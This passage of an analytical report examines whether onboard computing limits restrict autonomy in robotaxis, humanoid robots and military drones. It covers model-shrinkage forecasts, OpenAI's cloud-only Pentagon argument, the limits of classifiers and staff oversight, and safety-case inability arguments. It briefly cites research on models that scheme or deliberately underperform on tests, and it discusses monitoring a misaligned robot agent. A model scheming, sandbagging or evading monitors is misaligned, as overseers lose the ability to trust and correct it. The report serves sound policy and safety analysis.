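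If the connection drops, such a car can keep driving until it needs advice. It must also be able to stop somewhere reasonably safe without outside help, which engineers call reaching a minimal risk condition. In practice the car may block traffic, as about ten Cruise cars did in San Francisco in August 2023. The company blamed a music festival for overloading the mobile network.

Waymo had similar trouble in December 2025, when a power cut turned off many of the city's traffic lights. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, which they are designed to treat as four-way stops. But some sent requests for staff to confirm that it was safe to cross, and so many requests arrived at once that cars waited in traffic. A faster onboard computer would not have cleared the queue, because the software required those cars to request confirmation.

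Russia's Molniya drones carry much weaker computers and attack without any connection. Designers chose to make a robotaxi stop when it loses contact with its remote helpers, and to make the drone continue to its target.

### Ample computing, narrow autonomy

A driving model uses sensor data and a route to plan the car's path for the next few seconds. Developers train it to drive, not to book repairs or write programs. Other software checks the path, converts it into steering and braking, and keeps the car within the areas and weather conditions the company has approved. The driving model cannot send an email or choose a new destination, however much spare memory the car has.

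Adding a language model doesn't necessarily change what the car receives. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, a 2025 research model, writes a short explanation of the road situation before it chooses a path, but the car receives only the path. Its developers tested versions with up to 7 billion parameters and reported a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. At 4 bits each, 7 billion parameters would take up about a twentieth of one DRIVE AGX Thor's memory.

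These restrictions come from training and software, so anyone able to replace the software could run a general-purpose model on the same computer.

### Two layers of robot control

Robots that handle objects commonly divide the work between two models. A motor policy turns camera images and joint positions into movements many times a second. A slower reasoning model interprets the request, breaks it into steps and checks whether each has worked. In 2025 the American company Figure described a humanoid that carries both. Its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model ran seven to nine times a second, and its 80-million-parameter motor policy ran 200 times a second. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the two models would need about 3.5 gigabytes of memory.

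Other designers have put even the motor policy on a server. *Advancing Multi-Robot Networks via MLLM-Driven Sensing, Communication, and Computation* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a two-armed robot whose policy runs on a data-centre processor because the policy is too large for the onboard computer and would run too slowly there. Each control cycle lasts 100 milliseconds. The model takes 70 to 80 milliseconds and moving the images takes at least 1.5 to 3, which leaves 17 to 28 milliseconds for the network. A wired factory network can meet that limit, but the satellite link tested near Catania could not, because it took 40 to 50 milliseconds.

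The size problem in that example no longer applies to larger robots. One of the policies mentioned there, π0, has about 3.3 billion parameters, which take up less than 7 gigabytes even at 16 bits each.

Speed is harder to judge, because a single run of a model can produce many actions. *RoboECC* (2026) reports that real-time control needs more than 30 actions a second, while unoptimised models of this kind run only three to five times a second. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) uses a version of π0 that plans 50 actions at a time. At three runs a second, the robot needs only ten actions from each run to reach 30 a second.

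Because the robot works in batches, it acts on old pictures, which in this example are between a third and two-thirds of a second old. That delay is short enough for lifting a cup from a table but too long for catching one. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) points out that sending the pictures to a server makes them older still.

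### Where Google DeepMind's robot models run

Google DeepMind has used several of these arrangements.

| Model | Job | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics (March 2025) | Movement | Mostly in the cloud, with a small part on the robot |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (July 2026) | Movement | On the robot or a computer beside it |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (July 2026) | Reasoning and planning | On Google's servers |
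| Gemini Robotics 2.5 (November 2026) | Movement | Not reported |

In the first version, described in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the cloud model returned its output in under 160 milliseconds. A small decoder on the robot turned that output into movements and compensated for the delay. The whole process took about 250 milliseconds.

Google DeepMind's on-device model exists because many robots have to work without a network (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). It can learn to control a new two-armed robot from a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. On the Dexmate, one such robot, the model's success rate rose from 24.4% to 75.6% as the training data increased, while the previous model reached 33.3%. According to *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), it matches larger models on familiar tasks but struggles with unfamiliar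 ones and with robots that have many joints.

The reasoning model can plan tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and it can divide work among robots. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a demonstration in which the model sent a Spot to fetch a snack. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists the model as available through an online interface with no special hardware required, so Spot's older computer was no obstacle.

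Some of the robot's safety checks can also run on the server. Google DeepMind recommends pairing its motor policies with a reasoning model that judges whether an action is safe, and adding separate controls for collisions and force. Parada says ER 2 can stop a robot when someone comes too close. If the connection fails, a robot with only the on-device policy can still move its arms, but it loses both its planner and the model that judges whether its actions are safe. Google's terms forbid using ER 2 where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, so a factory needs a separate safety system in any case.

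Gemini Robotics 2.5 has produced the best factory result so far. At working Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, Apptronik humanoids picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96% of the time. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, an ER model followed the overall job while 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how long they took. If the 96% counts single parts, a person would have to correct 4 in every 100.

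Dotson (2026), in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model*, also reports the factory result, but neither account says where the two models ran. The ER model probably ran on Google's servers, since that is how Google offers it. The motor policy could have run on the robot, on a computer in the plant or partly in the cloud. The 96% therefore shows what a humanoid can do in a factory, but not whether it could do the same work using only its onboard computer.

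### General language models in a humanoid body

In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general language models could run a humanoid robot without a robot-specific model choosing its actions (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026). The test used a simulated Unitree G1 and ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

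OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But the models put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

The model that did the reasoning ran in a data centre. OpenAI does not publish Astra's weights, so a real G1 would need a connection to use the model. The robot's own computer could probably store and run the code, as with the programs in *Project Pilot*, but without the model nothing would rewrite that code when it failed in a new room.

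In research from July 2026, Anthropic found that frontier models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, and did better when they supervised an already trained controller. By late November, general language models held the top two places in an index of robot-control systems, ahead of every model designed for robots, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). But robots are still slow, and most of the index's real-robot tasks remain unsolved.

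In tests on a real two-armed robot, a model's success depended heavily on how it was connected to the robot's body. Toropov (2026), in *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 90% of the time at a hard object-selection test when it controlled the arms using what it saw, compared with 30% for conventional software. When Astra could only choose from ready-made movements described in text, it succeeded 25% of the time, even though the test was easier. The control method needed adjustments for the model's delay, and each attempt cost about $5.

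### Where the hardware claim is weakest

The claim is weakest for cars, because weight, power and price barely limit what a car can carry. It is nearly as weak for a large humanoid, whose single module can hold a model more than five times the size of the largest one the G1 could hold with the same share of memory set aside. For both machines, the general-agency claim now depends on the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones rather than on the size of the onboard computer. The mission-level claim is weaker still, because ER 2 already plans multi-step jobs for connected robots, and a larger robot could carry a sizeable planner of its own.

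Clumsiness holds robots back more than limited memory does. A robot that can't put a shirt in a washing machine can't do much harm that requires skilled hands, whatever model plans its actions. But clumsiness is an unreliable safeguard. Playground found no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August 2026, and then the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months. Cars can already drive well, and they don't need hands to be dangerous. Their software restrains them by accepting only approved roads and destinations, so their safety depends on who can change that software.

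## How long the limit is likely to last

A small drone cannot hold anything close to a frontier model today, but developers keep getting more ability out of fewer parameters. In November 2026 GovAI, an AI policy research institute, forecast that it will be at least one to three years (late 2027 to late 2029 at the earliest) before most drones can hold a model that performs as well as today's best. The forecast assumes that hardware constraints stay as they are and that models keep getting more efficient at the current rate.

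Frontier models need too much memory to run on drones, so GovAI estimates when a model that performs as well will be small enough. The estimate is a minimum because fitting on a drone is only one condition for being useful there. Large models have not yet proven reliable in changing conditions, and they are too slow for many fast tasks. GovAI therefore advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots, and Steckler likewise finds that drone autonomy still needs a lot of pilot involvement.

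GovAI expects armies to get sophisticated autonomy first from remote computers and from small numbers of large, expensive machines, while cheap mass-produced drones have less sophisticated autonomy. It also expects armies to field less robust systems sooner where mistakes would do less harm, such as in non-lethal work or in places without civilians or friendly troops.

### How fast models are shrinking

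The best-known estimate comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to score as well, divided by the number the model really has. Among open models released since 2023, the highest density grew by about 0.7% a day:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.007 per day ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months

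Xiao and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters a model needs to reach a given score halves every 3.3 months. The estimate is based on five benchmarks, and they note that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found in August 2025 that models able to run on one top gaming processor, costing under $2,500, matched the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The small models on its list have at most 33 billion parameters. An Orin NX can hold about 21 billion at 4 bits each, with a third of its memory set aside for other software. At Xiao and colleagues' rate, it would take another two months for a 21-billion-parameter model to match one with 33 billion, which would put a drone's module roughly 8 to 14 months behind the best models on exam scores.

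The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has also fallen quickly, by five- to tenfold a year according to *The Price of Progress* (2025). If price depended only on model size, the size needed to reach that score would halve every 3.6 to 5.2 months. But competition and better hardware also cut prices, so the size probably falls more slowly.

The model size needed to recall obscure facts does not seem to be shrinking. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked models 1,400 questions about facts that nobody can work out by reasoning, such as when an obscure museum opened. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. At Xiao and colleagues' rate, scores would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. Li's explanation is that developers can find more compact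 ways to reason, but a model has to store every separate fact somewhere.

### The extrapolation, worked through

The time until a model fits depends on how much it has to shrink and how long each halving takes:

months to wait = log₂(memory needed ÷ memory available) × months per halving

An Orin NX has 10.7 gigabytes of memory available for weights, by the same allowance as before. The memory needed is less certain because the leading companies do not publish the sizes of their models. Li estimates the sizes from the amount of factual knowledge in the models, and puts Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model of June 2026, at about 3.5 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The low end is credible because *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, reached Fable 5's score on a broad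 index of benchmarks. The table starts from 1 trillion and 3.5 trillion parameters, both at 4 bits per parameter.

The fast rate is one halving every 3.3 months. The slow rate comes from a comparison Li gives, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general exams. That tenfold reduction in parameters over about three years works out to one halving every 11 months.

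| Starting model | Memory at 4 bits | Shrinkage needed | Halvings | Wait at 3.3 months each | Wait at 11 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | 47 times | 5.6 | 1.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 3.5 trillion parameters | 1,750 GB | 164 times | 7.4 | 2.0 years | 6.7 years |

The rate matters much more than the starting size. Getting the size wrong by a factor of 3.5 adds six months at the fast rate, while using the slow rate instead adds more than three and a half years.

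GovAI's forecast of one to three years is toward the fast end, since it would require the trillion-parameter model to halve in size every 2.2 to 6.5 months. Ahmad Osman expects a similar speed. In a talk written up by AI Engineer, he predicted that a 32-gigabyte gaming processor would run a model as good as the open-weight GLM-5.2 by late 2027, about 18 months after the prediction, and called this conservative. By Li's method, GLM-5.2 has around a trillion parameters, so Osman's prediction would require a halving about every 4.5 months. NVIDIA's Deepu Talla claims that an 8-gigabyte module now equals the frontier models of a year earlier. That would require a halving roughly every two months, which is a good reason to doubt the claim outside a few favourable tests.

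For exam scores, the slow rate looks too pessimistic. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, and by its figures Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, which has 14 billion parameters, nearly 130 times fewer, passed GPT-4's score on a set of hard science questions within about ten months. Part of the reason may be that developers of frontier models focus on performance and do not try very hard to make the models small, which leaves room to shrink them.

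Better hardware and more compressed weights would shorten the wait only a little. Doubling the onboard memory would shorten it by one halving, or 3.3 to 11 months. Storing weights at 2.5 bits, as Kim did with little loss, would shorten it by about two-thirds of a halving. GovAI's assumption that hardware stays the same is reasonable for the smallest modules, since the Orin Nano 2, due in 2027, will have the same 8 gigabytes of memory as its predecessor.

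### If planning shrinks more slowly than exam scores

All these rates come from tests in which a model answers questions. A mission planner has to act, notice when something has gone wrong and try something else, and nobody has published a halving time for these skills. If the halving time for agentic ability were twice as long, the wait would be 3.1 to 4.0 years at the fast rate and 10 to 13.5 years at the slow one. GovAI's range would then be too short or barely right.

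Some evidence suggests a slower rate. In NAVER's drone tests of September 2026, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trailed GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, by about 16 percentage points. By Epoch AI's estimate, a model of that size should have caught up by about August 2026. NAVER did not test the newest Qwen of that size, which Kim used, so the true lag may be shorter. Training small models specifically to plan missions could also speed up progress for a while, as fine-tuning did for NAVER's pilot.

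Small models can also match large ones on one kind of test and fall well behind on another. Epoch AI's data include a 33-billion-parameter model from January 2025 and a 4-billion-parameter one from August 2025 that score almost the same on the hard science questions, 62.0% and 61.1%. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, the larger model scored 74% and the smaller one 52%. Model size therefore fell eightfold in under seven months with almost no loss on the science questions but a large loss on the broader test.

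Li's results suggest that some of this gap will last. Each tenfold increase in parameters raises a model's knowledge score by about 16 percentage points, so a 21-billion-parameter model would score roughly 27 points lower than a trillion-parameter one, both today and in 2030. A drone can make up for some of this with a database, since storage is far cheaper than working memory, and Cai and colleagues' drone already looked up safety notes this way. Obscure facts hardly matter for finding a vehicle or searching a valley. They matter more for a general agent, which has to deal with problems that nobody prepared notes for.

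The memory calculation leaves out speed. Many of the small models on Epoch AI's list are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. A 21-billion-parameter model that reads all its weights for each token can write at most 9.6 tokens per second on an Orin NX. If it needed 5,000 tokens to reach an answer, it would take at least 8.7 minutes, almost half the example quadrotor's flight. At the fraction of the maximum speed that Wu and colleagues achieved, the flight would end before the model finished. A mixture-of-experts model that reads 1.5 gigabytes per token could write the same number of tokens in as little as 73 seconds. A model with a given exam score may therefore fit in a drone's memory some years before a model with the same ability can run there fast enough to be usable.

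### Which models a drone maker can get

A drone without a data link can't use a frontier model that only its developer can run. GovAI notes that the leading American companies keep their weights private, put little effort into making models efficient outside data centres, and may refuse to let them run in combat zones because an enemy could steal the weights. That leaves drone makers with open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese.

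Open-weight models trail the best closed models by months. Raschka measures each open-weight model's lag from the first day a public closed model reached the same score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows until a better open model appears. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and separates the benchmarks with public questions from those with secret ones.

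| What is compared | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, best open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days, December 2026 | Raschka |
| Overall score, best American open-weight model (Ergo) | 177 days, December 2026 | Raschka |
| Overall capability index, average since January | 4 months, May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Length of task completed | 4.4 months, September 2026 | Mozilla |
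| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months, September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | 6–7 months, October 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Benchmarks with public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Benchmarks with secret questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

These comparisons all use the best models of any size, and the leading open ones are far too big for a drone. They show how soon an army could run near-frontier AI on its own server. For drones, they provide a starting point for estimating when equally capable models will be small enough to run on board. If models shrink at the fast rate, one as capable as Ergo would fit on an Orin NX by about mid-2028, two years after Fable 5 first reached that level.

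The longer lag on photographs of furniture is worth noticing, since a drone's work is mostly visual and spatial.

### A moving frontier

By the time a drone can run a model as good as today's best, better models will exist. According to Mozilla, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A drone whose model was 18 months behind the frontier could therefore handle only tasks about a tenth as long as the best model could, and it would still be that far behind after every upgrade. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep becoming capable of more valuable tasks.

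Mozilla finds that open models double their task length every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. In Epoch AI's figures, however, the average lag grew from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Both trends are based on a handful of releases, so neither is a firm basis for a forecast.

Whether an onboard model's absolute capability or its gap with frontier models matters for safety depends on who or what stands in the machine's way. If the obstacle doesn't improve, absolute capability is what matters. A better model in a data centre doesn't make a person at a petrol station harder to hit, and the Swedish drone that Downing describes chose its targets with a model far below the frontier. The same applies to planning. Once an onboard model can search a town and find a new route when a bridge is down, it will still be able to do so as frontier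 models improve. The hardware limit can only delay harms of this kind.

The gap between onboard and frontier models decides the outcome when the opponent also uses AI. A drone trying to get past decoys, jammers and interceptors run by frontier models may do worse each year even as its own model improves. The same might be true of a misaligned agent on a robot, if stronger models monitor its behaviour and can cut off its power or its orders. An 18-month lag could give the defenders a large advantage.

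Defenders benefit from a better model only if they have put it where the attack happens. Armies may do this around an air base, but few towns will, and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia evidently had no such defence. It therefore seems unwise to rely on the gap between defenders' models and onboard models to protect civilians, and safer to plan around how capable the onboard models are in absolute terms.

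### Reasons the limit might last longer

Benchmark scores overstate how capable small models are. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. Phi-3 Medium, for example, beat GPT-4 on the science questions, but GPT-4 rated 74 points higher in LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. A lead of that size means winning about 60% of the time. The doubling of the lag when questions are secret also suggests that scores are inflated, though that comparison covers open models in general. This objection is strong because it affects every estimate in this section based on exam scores, including the one that makes the slow rate look pessimistic.

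Memory prices, heat and batteries improve slowly, but GovAI's forecast already assumes no improvement in hardware, so slow progress cannot make it too optimistic. Hardware could make it too optimistic only by getting worse, and memory has recently become more expensive. If prices pushed drone makers from a 16-gigabyte module to an 8-gigabyte one, models would have to halve in size once more, which would take 3 to 11 months. GovAI's forecast is about most drones, and price may still be the barrier for the cheapest ones, since an Orin NX costs $999, more than three times as much as the first Molniya did.

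History suggests that armies will take longer to use such models than engineers take to fit them on board. The Strategist's *ADF must master the fight tonight before betting on tomorrow's autonomy* notes that the key research on flying drones by hand through a camera appeared around 2012, and that such drones became widely effective in war around 2022. Hobbyists and companies had adopted the technique within three or four years. Onboard AI will probably take less than a decade, because a large drone war is under way now and there was none for most of those ten years. Russia's Molniya drones went from being piloted by satellite to choosing their own targets within about six months.

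*LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, an essay in the Carnegie AI Safety newsletter, argues that an onboard language model is also limited by the context it receives, which is the information that satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies gather about the target and its surroundings. The United States and China collect far more of this information than anyone else. In 2024 the American Maven system took in 179 live feeds from land, sea, air, space and computer networks. Cheap guidance modules, which the essay prices at $150 to $620, have let poorer armies and armed groups strike much richer ones, and the essay argues that language models on drones would undo this. The essay describes a scenario in which drones circle in enemy airspace, receive a target's details over a narrow beam of light, and plan the strike themselves within minutes.

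This is a plausible account of who would gain most from capable onboard models, but it gives little reason to think the limit will last. The drones in the scenario also need a link to receive fresh data, and an army with such a link could send them a plan from a much larger model instead. Without a link, a drone has only what its owners loaded before launch. For a fixed target such as a power station, a map and some photographs may be enough, and Russia already loads pictures of the ground onto its V2Us. Context matters most for finding moving targets and for telling soldiers from civilians, so an attacker who doesn't care about telling them apart needs much less context.

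## The argument from limited hardware in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement and in safety cases

Companies have already made promises that rely on a drone's computer being less powerful than a data centre. On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work, and a day later it defended the deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI denied that the military could use its models to power autonomous weapons. One reason it gave was that the contract covers only models running in the cloud, which could not power fully autonomous weapons, "as this would require edge deployment".

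According to this argument, an autonomous weapon needs its model on board because an enemy can cut its link to a data centre. OpenAI's models stay in the data centre, so they cannot control such a weapon.

OpenAI relies on its own decision to keep its models off drones, whereas the usual hardware argument is that a capable model will not fit on a drone's small chip. OpenAI's promise therefore does not weaken as models shrink or onboard computers improve, but it covers only OpenAI's models.

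### The other safeguards in the agreement

OpenAI presented the cloud restriction as one of several protections. It runs a "safety stack", its own software around the model, which includes small models called classifiers that check the large model's inputs and outputs and can block them. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms. It also says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies on autonomous weapons in force at signing, even if the government later loosens them.

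The contract's wording on weapons is narrower than OpenAI's public red line, which rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Under the contract, the Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy is a 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* points out that this directive bans neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons, and only requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. A weapon that satisfied the Pentagon's reviewers might therefore fall outside the contract's ban.

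Much therefore depends on the technical restrictions. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses". But Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's work on robotics and consumer hardware, resigned on 7 March and said that lethal autonomy without human authorisation had deserved more deliberation.

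### Anthropic's objection

Anthropic had turned down a similar arrangement, according to The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic's killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon*. During its talks with the Pentagon, someone suggested settling the argument over weapons with a promise to keep Anthropic's models in the cloud, where they might put together intelligence before an operation but would not decide whom to kill. Anthropic replied that modern military systems no longer have a clear boundary between cloud and edge, which in the reporter's paraphrase is "less a wall and more of a gradient". Drones can communicate through mesh networks that include data centres, and armies will want to keep them connected because a better connection gives a drone access to a better model.

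This account comes from one unnamed source. The talks collapsed because the Pentagon wanted to analyse bulk data on Americans, not because of the cloud question.

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, is more sympathetic to OpenAI's position. In an interview for Schneider's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, he uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without human intervention. He says such weapons generally won't have data links, so a model that works only through the cloud "almost by definition" can't power one.

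That conclusion doesn't follow from the definition alone, which depends on whether a person has to intervene, not on whether a link exists. The directive explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as they can attack without further input. A link can also connect a weapon to a computer that nobody is monitoring. Horowitz is right about a weapon built to fight under heavy jamming. But Russia's relay and fibre-optic drones show that a link often survives, and a cloud model can then do much of the computing.

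Cloud models already contribute to strikes without running on the weapon. In March, US Central Command reportedly used Anthropic's models for "target identification" in its bombing of Iran (The Intercept, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026). Horowitz would call this decision support, and worries about it more than about drones because senior commanders may trust such tools too much. The two sides therefore agree on many of the facts but disagree about how much of an attack the word "weapon" covers. OpenAI's argument applies to the last decision, made by a drone that is out of contact, but not to a frontier model that chooses where the drone will look.

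### What classifiers and staff can check

Field (2026) reports a more practical objection in the Verge article *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance*. According to a source familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations, classifiers could not confirm that a person had reviewed an AI system's decision to attack before the strike.

If someone asks the model to rank twelve vehicles by military importance, the request and the answer look the same whether an officer then studies the list for ten minutes or a program sends the top entry straight to a drone. A classifier checks only what passes through the model, and any human review happens elsewhere. A company could require the military's software to report each approval, but it would then have to trust that software.

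The same source said that OpenAI's classifiers would not be allowed to block anything the government considered legal. OpenAI says it keeps full control over its safety stack. The public can't tell which account is closer to the truth. The Intercept obtained contract papers through a lawsuit. They include a 27 February amendment with a section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely.

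Staff could notice things that a classifier misses, such as whether anyone reads the model's output. The amendment allows OpenAI to place engineers in combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations. But their task is to help the military use the system. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told employees that the company doesn't get to make operational decisions. Suppliers may not learn what happened afterwards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know whether its tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

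The model's refusals are another safeguard. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a request for "minimal refusal rates" in a clause of the released papers. OpenAI says it rejected this language and that the final contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Even if OpenAI is right, the Pentagon evidently wanted fewer refusals.

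### What has changed since February

OpenAI and the Pentagon amended the agreement on 2 March to add language on domestic surveillance, but they did not change the weapons terms. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the next day that the agreement still limited the models to "cloud networks".

In July OpenAI published general principles for national security work. It said in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) that they apply to the Pentagon agreement and are consistent with its earlier restrictions. The principles don't promise cloud-only deployment or mention edge devices. OpenAI says people must decide the type of target, the limits on time and place, and the constraints on the system's use, but that human judgment does not require "a human decision on every discrete system action". It allows work on targeting with "heightened scrutiny".

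The Swedish drone that chose its own target inside an area people had drawn might meet that standard. OpenAI has not publicly dropped the cloud restriction. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed the ban on directing autonomous weapons. But a company following only the July principles could put a model on a drone.

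The restriction never covered all of OpenAI's technology. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, according to AFP's *OpenAI releases free, downloadable models in competition catch-up* (2025). Three months later, the US military and its contractors were showing considerable interest in running them offline, according to CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025). The smaller model nearly fits on an Orin NX.

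Two weeks before the agreement, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported on OpenAI's work translating orders for the Pentagon's drone swarm challenge. That work may involve such a model. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge*, a weaker source, adds that OpenAI would supply only an open version of its model. None of this breaks the February promise, which covered models supplied under the contract.

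OpenAI's cloud restriction does not bind the Pentagon's other suppliers. On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. They include NVIDIA and Reflection, a start-up that DW describes as making powerful open-source AI. Senator Warren's office complains in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about the guardrails in these contracts.

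### Inability arguments

OpenAI's reasoning resembles part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and railways. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers of advanced AI could write them. The developer defines the system and its setting, names the outcomes it must prevent, and argues first that no part of the system will cause those outcomes on its own, then that the parts will not cause them together.

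An inability argument, the simplest kind they describe, claims that the AI system could not cause the unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A control argument accepts that the system might be capable of harm and claims that measures around it would prevent that harm. Under these definitions, OpenAI made a control argument, because its models are among the most capable in the world and the protection comes from where they run and who monitors them.

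Later work developed the evidence that an inability argument needs. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for arguing that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. They start with ways an attacker might use the model, turn these into test tasks, and specify how hard testers must try to get good performance. If the model still fails, that supports the claim. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) applied similar reasoning to scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They distinguished models that cannot scheme from models that might scheme but cannot do serious harm by it. Phuong and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind then ran 16 tests of stealth and situational awareness, and argued from the models' poor results that models of the time almost certainly couldn't cause severe harm by scheming.

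These arguments stop holding as models improve. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

A hardware version has an advantage over all of these because testers can't miss 500 gigabytes of memory on a chip, whereas they might underestimate a model that deliberately does badly on a test, or fail to find the prompt that brings out its best work.

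But an argument from a drone's limited memory has to prove much more, because it must hold for every model that anyone could load onto the drone, including models nobody has trained yet. Goemans and colleagues' template covers one model, which testers can examine for weeks.

### The hardware argument as a chain

Written out in full, the argument that a device is safe because of its limited computer has five premises:

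1. Need: the harm requires the abilities of a capable model.
2. Fit: the device cannot hold such a model.
3. Reach: the device cannot use one over a link.
4. Alteration: nobody can change the device so that it holds or reaches one.
5. Substitutes: no smaller model or ordinary program has the abilities the harm requires.

Need and Substitutes are easy to confuse. Need is about what the task requires, while Substitutes is about what the technology can do. Disrupting a city's deliveries for a week, for example, may require something that can plan, but a well-trained small model may plan well enough.

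The conclusion requires all five premises. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on whether they tend to fail together. If they fail independently, it is 59%. If any premise is false, the device may still be safe, but its small computer is no longer proof of that.

The table tests the premises for a small drone with an Orin NX and an ordinary radio, whose owner is free to modify it.

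| Premise | Target-level autonomy | Mission-level autonomy | General agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Fails: Phalanx guns on ships have fired by algorithm since the 1980s, as Horowitz notes | Unknown: a few simple rules could explain the V2U's group attack, but NAVER's hardest team task defeated most models | Holds by definition, since these are the harms that take open-ended planning |
| Fit | Fails: Wang and colleagues' largest weed detector needs about 1% of the module's memory | Holds if the job takes a frontier model, but a large humanoid or a car can carry a sizeable planner | Holds for now: a trillion parameters take 500 GB at 4 bits, and the module has 16 |
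| Reach | Fails: the models in NAVER's real flights steered a drone over Wi-Fi | Fails: an order to search another valley takes a few dozen bytes | Fails: Gorpynich connected Claude to a $100 drone |
| Alteration | Fails: a cheap module let Russia's Molniya choose its own targets | Fails: Russian forces added Starlink terminals to Molniyas, and a remote planner could use such a link | Fails for the same reason, though adding enough memory would ground a small quadrotor |
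| Substitutes | Fails: Wu and colleagues' small onboard model completed 91 of 101 real tasks | Unknown: nobody has trained a small model to command and then tested it on unfamiliar missions | Holds for now: GovAI expects a wait of at least one to three years |

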